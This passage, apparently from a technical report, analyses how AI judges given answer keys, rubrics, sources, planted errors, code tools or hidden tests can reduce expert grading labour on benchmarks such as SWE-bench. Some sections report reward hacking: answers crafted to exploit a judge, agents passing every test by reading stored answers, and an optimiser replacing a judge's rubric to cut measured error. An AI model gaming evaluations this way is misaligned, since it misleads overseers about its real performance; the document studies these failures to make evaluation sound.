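Complete responses in the test were unusually easy to recognize because they were exact copies of the reference. The result also depends on the test's strict standard for omissions. Zhang was more lenient about omissions when he labelled 60 responses himself, and on those, checking the response's claims worked slightly better than the general prompt. Developers need to decide whether an incomplete answer counts as correct before choosing how the judge should compare answers with the reference.

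A model could also try to exploit the comparison, for example by giving a vague answer or listing several answers in the hope that one matches. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, so the high agreement they report applies to models that were simply trying to answer. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious. *ATLAS* leaves less room for persuasion by extracting the final answer and showing the judge only that.

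In *No Free Labels*, judges also wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models. A human reference narrowed this gap but did not close it. Chandak and colleagues found no such preference with short answers.

### Whether a key saves any labels

If every item has an answer key and a program can match answers to it, as with MATH, the developer has already paid for the ground truth. The small judge's τ of 17 on MATH is good evidence that matching is easy, but the judge saves no expert labels there because the program grades every answer at almost no cost.

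Someone still has to compare each open answer with the key, but a judge can do this, so the expert writes one key per item instead of grading every answer. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and an expert needs 3 hours to write each key and half an hour to grade an answer without one. Grading every answer directly takes experts 250 hours per model. Writing the keys takes them 1,500 hours once, and auditing the judge's grades on 50 answers then takes 25 hours per model.

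The keys take less time than direct grading when there are seven or more models. For three models, the keys take 1,575 hours and direct grading takes 750. For ten models, the keys take 1,750 hours and direct grading takes 2,500.

This comparison favours the keys, because 50 audited answers and an imperfect judge give a less precise estimate than 500 expert grades. Suppose the judge has a ρ² of 0.9, which means a τ of 10 with unlimited verdicts. Under Arawjo's formula for a limited number of outputs, its verdicts and the 50 audits give about the same precision as 263 expert labels. An expert could grade 263 answers directly in about 132 hours.

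| Models | Grading all 500 answers | Keys, judge and 50 audits | Direct grading to the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 hours | 1,575 hours | 395 hours |
| 7 | 1,750 hours | 1,675 hours | 921 hours |
| 10 | 2,500 hours | 1,750 hours | 1,316 hours |
| 15 | 3,750 hours | 1,875 hours | 1,974 hours |

At equal precision, a judge given answer keys reduces the labels needed per model about fivefold, but the keys cost more than the total saving until the fifteenth model is evaluated.

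Keys also make human grading faster, and that saving should not be credited to the judge. The analysts in *No Free Labels* worked with references, and a preview of the paper's published annotations lists 47 grading times with a median of 276, presumably seconds. That is under five minutes per grade, whereas each question took about an hour to create. If keys cut grading in the example from 30 minutes to 6, experts could grade all the answers of ten models in 2,000 hours, including the time to write the keys. Adding the judge would reduce this to 1,550. Together, the keys and the judge would save 950 hours compared with expert grading without keys, and 500 of those hours would come from the keys alone. However, experts who audit with the key can overlook its errors, so some audits should still be done without it.

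Developers can make answer keys with less work. The experiment with GPT-4o's references suggests that an expert can confirm a model's draft instead of writing an answer. Hao and colleagues generated new problems together with their solutions. For 1,051 of their altered problems, a model changed the steps of a known solution and then wrote a question to fit the new solution. A manual check of a tenth of these found no substantive errors, which puts the share with such errors below about 3% with 95% confidence. The method produces variations on problems that people have already solved, so it can't supply keys for entirely new kinds of task.

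The number of models graded also depends on who runs the evaluation. A developer who tests every training checkpoint may grade fifteen models within weeks, while a one-off comparison of three models would never save as much work as it takes to write the answer keys.

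## Judges given rubrics, sources or hidden facts

Many expert tasks have no single correct answer. For example, there are many good ways to reply to a patient or replicate an experiment. Developers can still help the judge by giving it information such as a list of points a good answer should contain, documents the answer should agree with, or the location of a planted error.

### How a rubric divides the verdict

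A rubric lists criteria for one task. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree that starts with the paper's main contributions and branches until an expert who knows the paper could check each end point in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 end points in total, and the agents never see the rubrics.

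A rubric can also make up for what the judge doesn't know. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had three models score 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. The models differed widely in how well their scores separated correct answers from false ones when they used one generic rubric for all questions, but much less when the rubrics named specific facts.

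The saving in expert labels depends on how mistakes on single criteria add up. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, answers meet ten on average with a standard deviation of three, and the judge marks 5% of criteria wrongly. If the mistakes are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about one criterion. The formula for τ also works for totals, with ρ as the correlation between the judge's total and the expert's, and here it gives a τ of 8.7.

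Now suppose the mistakes are concentrated in a few answers. One answer in ten is so fluent that the judge marks all 20 criteria as met, and the judge marks every other answer correctly. About ten of the 20 marks on each fluent answer are wrong, so the error rate is still 5%. But τ falls to 1.7, because a fluent answer gets the same total as an excellent one.

The order reverses if an answer has to meet every criterion to pass. A judge with independent mistakes gets all 20 marks right only 36% of the time, so it fails nearly two thirds of perfect answers, while the judge that is too generous to fluent answers passes all of them.

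In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the right marks were known. The judge marked 4.7% of the points wrongly, almost always by accepting one that was missing. Its totals correlated at 0.921 with the true totals, which gives a τ of 6.6. Independent mistakes at the same rates would have given a τ of about 10, but the mistakes clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 mistakes. When an answer needed six points to pass, the judge's pass-or-fail decision was wrong 10% of the time, about twice its error rate on single points.

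### Answers the rubric did not foresee

These calculations assume that the rubric total is the correct grade. If the developer wants to know whether experts would call an answer good, a judge can apply the rubric perfectly and still be wrong.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are good, but 105 of those solve the problem in a way that meets none of the listed criteria. Suppose also that 90 of the 300 bad answers meet every criterion but contain a serious error that no criterion covers. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reject the 105 good answers and accept the 90 bad ones, and τ would be 1.4. Fixing only one of the two gaps would raise τ to about 2.7. Studies that compare a judge's marks with an expert's on the same criteria can't detect this loss, because the expert uses the same incomplete list.

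Farrow and colleagues tested for errors that no rubric criterion covers. They took OpenAI o3's answers to health questions, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

One of the benchmarks was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health questions with criteria written by physicians. The most common result there was a tie between the original and altered versions. With each tie counted as half a win, the original won 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed they mattered. A physician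 writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should send the patient to hospital, but can't list every possible wrong dose.

Farrow and colleagues also added criteria that named each type of error. The judge then caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

### Agreement with experts on single criteria

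Three studies show how well judges apply such criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, checks English-language judges against 852 physician marks on 52 HealthBench cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, compares its judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 marks each. For PaperBench, experts graded partial replications of five papers.

All three report an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. F1 equals accuracy if met and unmet criteria are equally common and the judge errs equally often on both. The last column is calculated as if both conditions hold.

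| Comparison | F1 | τ on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and physicians, HealthBench cases in *JHealthBench-L* | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| One physician and another, same cases | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Judge and physicians, *ClinConsensus* | 0.81 and 0.84 | 1.6 and 1.9 |
| o3-mini and experts, PaperBench | 0.83 | 1.8 |

The τ for a whole answer could be higher, because independent mistakes partly cancel, or lower if they cluster.

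Disagreement between physicians also limits label savings. On 911 criteria in the Japanese version, two physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. If each physician's mark is the consensus view plus independent errors, even a judge that always matched the consensus would have a ρ² of only about 0.51 with a single physician's marks, so τ would be about 2. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, even after allowing for how individual physicians treat individual criteria. No physician marked the same case twice, so the study couldn't measure how much of that is chance. Combining several physicians' marks would make each label more reliable but also more expensive.

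PaperBench is the clearest case of a weak solver serving as a useful judge. o3-mini scored only 2.6% on the rubrics when it attempted the tasks itself, compared with 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it marked 83% of criteria correctly as a judge. Its 2.6% probably understates its ability, since it often stopped early and struggled with its tools, but the contrast is still large. Grading one attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, whereas an expert needs tens of hours. Grading with the larger model o1 cost about $830 and was only one point more accurate.

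The saving in labels is smaller than that contrast suggests. For an agent that meets 21% of the criteria, marking every criterion as unmet would agree with the experts 79% of the time. If o3-mini's p and q were both 83% for that agent, its τ on single criteria would be 1.5. Each rubric also took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors.

### More judges and more specialised judges

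A panel of judges could help if its members made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with three ordinary language models and two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All five marked 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion from seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, the three language models were right 70.4 to 79.6% of the time.

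The researchers then looked at the 84 most confident mistakes that one decision model, Jev, had made on rating-scale tasks such as essays and dialogues. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if mistakes were independent. The pattern was similar on HealthBench. Some of the 84 may not be real mistakes, because human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 cases that had several raters. Even so, the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than the best single judge's.

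Giving each judge a different job worked better in Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. The problems ask for a final answer and a sound argument. On 80 solutions marked by people, a single judge that assessed everything at once agreed poorly with the human marks. The researchers replaced it with five judges:

- one compares the final answer with the reference, and was right every time;
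- one looks for general claims based only on a few examples (91% accuracy);
- one looks for gaps in the logic (96%);
- one looks for rounded numbers where the argument needs exact ones (96%);
- one checks the arithmetic by turning it into code (71%).

Their average F1 was 0.93, but that describes the judges separately, and a solution has to satisfy all five. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions. The final verdict would be right more often than that, because a solution with two flaws still fails if a judge misses one of them. But one wrong objection is enough to reject a sound solution. This matters because few solutions are sound. The model o1 gave the right final answer to 62.5% of the test problems, but only 8.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. Part of the improvement over the single judge may also come from Sheng and colleagues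 choosing the models for the four judges of reasoning partly for their performance.

### Legal exams

Legal exams are a hard test of this kind of help because most of the marks are for the argument. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. On the written part, the official committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. GPT-4o, grading with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85.

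The largest difference was in the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave all three models zero and GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. Debiasing could remove a constant error, but GPT-4o's overall marks were too high by between 51 and 77 points. Three scripts are too few to estimate how closely its marks track the committee's. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was given the correct analysis. The paper's results section lists the analysis among the judge's inputs, but the description of the method mentions only the criteria. Those criteria name general qualities, such as whether the text uses applicable laws, so without the analysis GPT-4o would have had to rely on its own knowledge of the law.

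In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a reference solution for each of 81 German public-law cases, averaging about 7,000 words. Three open models graded essays by 32 models against these solutions, and the median of their three grades was the final score. As a check, the judges also graded the reference solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0. Both are easy to recognize with the reference at hand.

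The three judges disagreed most about the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, giving it average scores of 70, 74 and 90. Their scores for each of the four weakest models were within five points of one another. The judges scored only 30 to 44 when they wrote the essays themselves, so they were grading a much better solver. Strong essays probably depart from the reference in legally sound ways more often than weak ones do. The judges were supposed to give credit for such departures, which takes legal judgement that the reference can't supply.

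Human examiners disagree too. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many examiners regraded the same law answers, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. They also cite BenGER, another German exam benchmark, whose judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human markers' scores. If the correlation were the same within one model's essays, τ would be 2.4.

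### Source documents

Some answers have to agree with a document, such as the article a summary describes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges with and without such material on seven public benchmarks. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

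On a benchmark of claims that people had checked against sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. For label savings, the source raises the highest possible τ from about 1.2 to about 2.4.

In these tests, the evaluated model had usually seen the same source as the judge, so the source was not privileged information. It is privileged when the model answers from memory. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source material helps models answer questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 44.6% right without the material, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 92.6% right with all of it. If Llama graded Haiku's answers by solving each question with the material and comparing the results, and p and q were both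 92.6%, its τ would be 3.6.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it could find with all of it. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A reference answer can also make a judge less precise. For news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but an article has many acceptable summaries.

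### Planted errors and behaviours

Someone who plants an error knows where it is without asking an expert. A developer could change one dose in a hospital letter and ask the evaluated model to review the letter. The model has to check every line, while the judge only has to see whether the review mentions that dose. A developer could also train a test model to recommend one company's products whenever a user mentions money, then ask the evaluated model to find the test model's unusual behaviour. The judge compares the evaluated model's report with a one-sentence description of the trained behaviour.

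Checking whether a review found a planted error is close to matching a short answer with a key, which even small models do well, although a vague review can be hard to classify. The hidden fact covers only the planted error, so if the review reports a different one, the judge has no privileged information about whether it is real. Before any errors were planted, Farrow and colleagues ran a fact-checking program on some of o3's answers, and it flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of them. Nobody checked how many of the flagged claims were real errors.

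Planted errors are also a cheap way to estimate q. But a judge that catches planted errors may miss natural ones, for several reasons:

- Planted errors come from a list of known types. Farrow and colleagues used 13.
- An inserted error changes one passage and may contradict the rest of the answer, whereas a strong model's own mistakes tend to fit the reasoning around them.
- Farrow and colleagues discarded altered answers if a model could not confirm that the intended error was there, which removes some of the errors that models find hardest to recognize.
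- The judge may share the evaluated model's natural mistakes, but it has no particular reason to share planted ones.

Similarly, a behaviour that developers train in deliberately may be simpler and more consistent than one that arises by accident. But some planted errors, such as a single altered number, may be harder to notice than a typical natural error.

Suppose a model scores 90% and the judge accepts 99% of its correct answers. If the judge catches 95% of planted errors, the developer would expect a τ of 6.8, a nearly sevenfold saving in labels. If it catches only 60% of natural errors, the real τ is 1.95, and a developer who planned for 6.8 would have collected far too few labels. Using the planted errors to correct the score would be worse. With the true p of 99% and the planted-error q of 95%, the older correction method would report a score of 93.7% instead of 90%, and collecting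 more verdicts would not reduce that 3.7-point error.

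## Judges that run code, tests and searches

A judge without an answer key can gather its own evidence by running a program, searching the web or testing software, and base its verdict on the result. The hope is that a weak model with a good tool will make fewer mistakes than a strong model without one.

### From a claim to a verdict

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge that runs Python code to choose between two replies. The user has asked for a letter to a friend, in English, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The judge turns this request into two claims it can check, that the text has no lower-case letters and that it has at least 40 O's, and writes a few lines of code to check both. The first reply has 58 O's and the second has 60, but the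 second also contains lower-case letters, so the judge picks the first.

Qwen3-8B judged the same replies by reading them. It counted 23 O's in the first and 20 in the second, decided that both had failed, and then chose the second for having more O's, contradicting its own counts.

Running code prevents that kind of mistake, but others can enter at each step:

- The judge may choose the wrong check. A page containing nothing but O's would pass the code above.
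- The judge may misread the result. A program that finishes without an error message can still give wrong answers.
- The tool may cover too few cases and miss a rare failure.

Irrelevant checks and small samples mostly lead the judge to accept wrong outputs, which lowers q. A test with a wrong expected result makes the judge reject correct outputs, which lowers p.

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied the second step with programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They made a broken version of each of 32 working programs, for example by flipping a sign, so that it still ran but the physics was wrong. Two models judged each program by reading it, and could then run it and revise their verdicts. Running the code raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, by 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with extended reasoning, was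 already right 93% of the time from reading alone and gained 1.9 points.

The smaller gain still saves labels. If half the programs are valid and the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects programs equally often, increasing its accuracy from 93% to 94.9% raises τ from 3.8 to 5.2.

But running the code sometimes misled the weaker judge. When the programs contained misleading comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid ones after running them, and it reversed some of its correct rejections. Even with extended reasoning, its explanation missed every real defect in 31% of the broken programs it correctly rejected. These verdicts still count towards agreement, but the judge may do worse when a defect has less visible effects.

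### A judge trained to use Python

Xu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models, called TIR-Judge, to use a Python tool when judging. The models learned by trial and error from about 26,000 examples of better and worse replies. A judge received full reward for a correct verdict only if its code ran without errors, it called the tool at most three times, and its output followed the required format. A correct verdict that failed any of these conditions received a tenth of the full reward. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge received full reward only if it didn't use the tool, so it also learned when code was unnecessary.

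On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several replies, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 86.4% in mathematics. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 65.2%, apparently without tools. Python can do arithmetic but can't supply facts that a small model never learned, and on questions of fact the small judge scored 59.3%, while both large models scored about 83%.

Access to Python without the training hardly helped. The next table shows how often judges picked a correct reply over a wrong one. The last column covers instructions that a program can check, such as the one about capitals.

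| Judge | Mathematics | Programming | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reading only | 83.1% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with Python, no extra training | 83.3% | 58.9% | 62.3% |
| TIR-Judge 4B | 93.3% | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, trained to judge by reading | 95.4% | 74.6% | 63.3% |

RM-R1, a text-only judge eight times as large as TIR-Judge, did slightly better than it in mathematics and clearly better in programming. Running Python made the largest difference on checkable instructions, where even RM-R1 scored not far above chance. Part of TIR-Judge's improvement comes from its training, so Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data without Python. That version did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety.

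These figures don't give p and q for single answers, because every pair contains exactly one correct reply. They apply to an evaluation that asks which of two equally good models gives the better reply more often. If the judge's mistakes favour neither model, TIR-Judge's accuracy corresponds to a τ of 4.0 in mathematics and 1.9 for checkable instructions, compared with 1.8 and 1.05 for the untrained model.

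### Where tools did not help

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adds tools to an existing judge. A model decides which tools suit the replies. One tool splits a reply into separate facts and searches the web for each, another runs code, and a third uses code to check mathematics. A model then uses the results to pick the better reply. If no tool seems useful, the system keeps the original judge's verdict.

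The tools helped most with hard programming problems, where a strong baseline judge picked the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. The judges did worse than chance without tools because they preferred GPT-4's wrong programs to the correct human ones, perhaps because of style. Debiasing can still get some use from a judge that does worse than chance by giving its verdicts a negative weight, so adding tools saves few extra labels. In a comparison of two equally good models, τ rises only from 1.06 to 1.24.

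When GPT-4o judged long factual answers with only a brief prompt, adding search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. A longer prompt, which also told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without any tools and 80% with search. A developer who tested only the brief prompt would have attributed the whole improvement to search, although better instructions could have achieved most of it without any tools.

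On a set of school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed, accuracy stayed around 56% with tools, and the best judge without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, accuracy fell by up to nine points, possibly because running the code introduced errors. Strong judges were right more than 97% of the time on these tasks without tools, and a fall from 97% to 88% would reduce τ from 8.6 to 2.4 in a comparison of equally good models.

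Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 of the system's mistakes. It had chosen the wrong tool in nine of them, for instance by checking facts when the better reply was a refusal on safety grounds. The judge was wrong both with and without tools in 18.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that read code without running it. It gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one incorrect. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1% accuracy, but only 62.2% on the hardest code-writing pairs. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. When judges scored each program separately, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Removing comments from the code lowered accuracy on average, which suggests that judges rely partly on the programmer's description of what the code does.

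*CodeJudgeBench* determines its correct answers by running tests, so a judge with those tests would score 100% by definition. Judging is harder without the tests, even for a judge that can run code. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.5% on this benchmark by only reading the code and 66.3% when it could run Python.

One likely reason is that a judge writing its own test has to know the right output for each input. Jiang and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking judges to pick the correct test from a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 79.5% of the time, while several models that don't reason at length scored close to chance.

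*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider range of designs. Among 34 tool-using judges in the survey, running code and searching were the most common methods. Others used mathematical solvers, inspected images or operated an application to see how it behaved. Some judges choose a tool by a fixed rule, such as the type of question. Others search only when their evidence is weak, or choose each check based on the previous result. CodeVisionary, for example, runs the software, analyses its code, inspects its user interface and searches the web before giving a score.

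A comparison on three benchmarks shows no general advantage for tool-using or multi-part judges. TIR-Judge scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, ten points above the best of three text-only judges trained to reason, but the other four tool-using or multi-part judges scored below all three. On JudgeBench, the best text-only judge scored one point higher than TIR-Judge. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. You et al. also point out that these benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of replies, which only partly test a judge's ability to seek evidence.

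### Hidden tests as an answer key

Software evaluations usually avoid the problem of finding the right outputs by using tests people have already written. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The evaluated model receives the project's code and one of these reports or requests, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch succeeds if the changed code passes both the tests that failed before the original developers fixed the problem and the tests that already passed.

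The model never sees these tests. They are privileged information because the original developers wrote or updated them knowing how they had solved the problem. The tests are therefore something like an answer key for the program's behaviour, and running them takes no judgement. An AI judge that always followed their result would have the same p and q as the tests.

A test suite covers only a few of the inputs on which a correct patch has to work. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench narrows the check further by running only the test files that the original developers changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that other test files cover.

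In one example, the mathematics library SymPy crashed when users created an ordinary point with a certain setting switched off. A model's patch passed the tests, but the patched program also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have refused. An additional test comparing the patch with the original fix revealed the error.

### How often the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks left after engineers tried to remove faulty ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to it. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such audits.

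Suppose 80% of a model's patches pass the original tests, a fifth of those are wrong, and the tests never reject a correct patch. Of 1,000 patches, 640 are correct, 160 are wrong but pass, and 200 are wrong and fail. The tests have a q of about 56% and a τ of 1.8, so they would save less than half of the expert reviews even with no wrong rejections.

Project maintainers apply a broader standard than whether a patch passes the tests. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches from three projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) This figure is adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers,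 who accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. A developer who cares only about whether the program works would count fewer of them as wrong. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review.

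METR's figures give rough estimates of p and q. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 patches passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate, so about 32% of all patches both passed and met the maintainers' standard. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. If the same share of all failing patches was valid, p is about 95%, q about 64% and τ about 1.5.

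An audit by OpenAI found many more tests that reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. In one task they looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned.
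- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI estimated earlier. If models solved the faulty tasks as often as the others but the tests rejected every correct solution to them, p would be at most 84%.

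This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of valid patches for only one task in 27, but the two audits measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches that had failed. A model's patch may be wrong even when the task's tests are flawed, and METR's sample was small.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. The second problem was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated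 review.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

The company Datacurve estimated both kinds of error, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It drew 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. An AI judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. Based on the judge's decisions, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

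The next table converts the results of these audits into label savings. The calculations assume that Datacurve's figures are shares of wrong and correct patches, respectively, and that half the patches are correct.

| Tests and standard of correctness | Share correct | p | q | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, maintainers' standard (METR) | 33% | 95% | 64% | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests (*SWE-ABS*), 80% passing | 64% | 100% (assumed) | 56% | 1.8 |
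| SWE-Bench Pro, AI judge (VentureBeat) | 50% | 76% | 91.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE, AI judge (VentureBeat) | 50% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 36 |

If Datacurve's percentages are instead shares of all patches, τ for SWE-Bench Pro falls to about 1.2. The high value for DeepSWE suggests that careful tests can save many expert reviews, but that value depends on an AI judge's verdicts. A fault that both the tests and the judge missed would not appear in either error rate.

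### Why optimisation weakens a test

All these error rates describe particular models at a particular time. They can change when a developer uses tests to train a model or to choose among its outputs, because the wrong outputs that remain are the ones the tests miss.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. Two test suites each accept every correct patch. The model can see the first suite, which catches 320 of the wrong patches. The second is hidden and catches 360, so its q is 90%. The two suites largely catch the same mistakes, and the hidden one catches only 48 of the 80 wrong patches that the visible one misses.

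If the model now submits only patches that pass the visible suite, 600 correct and 80 wrong ones remain. The hidden suite's q on these is 60%. A developer who assumed it was still 90% would expect a τ of 8.9, but the real value is 2.3.

Selecting on the hidden suite is even worse. It leaves 640 patches that all pass, of which 600 are correct and 40 are wrong. The tests give a score of 100% when the true score is about 94%. The tests' q is zero and their τ is one, so they save no labels.

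Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar cases from several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a score. In one case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%. In another, the rewriting program replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unusable, so the software recorded a default middle score for each. The measured error went down, and the program chose the broken prompt as the best one. These cases come from one developer's work with small test sets, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

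A model can also benefit from knowledge of the tests without looking for a way around them. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so each had seen at least part of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning for one task, it recalled the project's release notes and a parameter name from them that was required by the tests but not by the description.

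Such knowledge makes p differ between models, because a patch that uses the expected name passes while an equally good patch with another name fails. A comparison between the two models then partly measures which one has memorized the project better, and a correction based on one model's p and q would be wrong for the other.

Stronger tests fix some of this. *SWE-ABS* finds the parts of a program that the reference patch affects and writes tests for those the original suite missed. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. But a test written using the reference patch can require incidental details of that patch. An inspection of all 500 tasks found such tests in 53, and the researchers revised or removed them before counting any patches as wrong.

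Leaving the 53 faulty tasks in could have had a large effect. Suppose the stronger tests raise q from 56% to 95% for the earlier model with 64% correct patches. If the tests still accept every correct patch, τ rises to 13. If they reject every correct patch for the faulty tasks, p falls to about 89% and τ is only 3.1. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* therefore recommends checking how many correct patches a strengthened suite keeps as well as how many wrong ones it catches.

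Wahi's repairs limit what the system under test can exploit. They keep answers out of the agent's reach, exclude a fixed set of cases from the optimisation, and let mechanical checks overrule an AI judge's approval. Wahi also plants cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Debiasing also offers protection, as long as experts label a fresh sample of each new model's outputs, including ones that passed the tests, and judge correctness for themselves. If wrong outputs now pass the tests more easily, the margin of error will be wider than one calculated from an old estimate of q.

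### When the evaluated model has the same tools

A comparison in which only the judge can run code gives it an advantage that may disappear in use, because developers usually let coding models run programs and tests while they work. If the evaluated model tests its own patch and fixes what fails, it has made the selection in the example above before the judge sees the patch. A judge that repeats the same tests will find almost none of the remaining errors.

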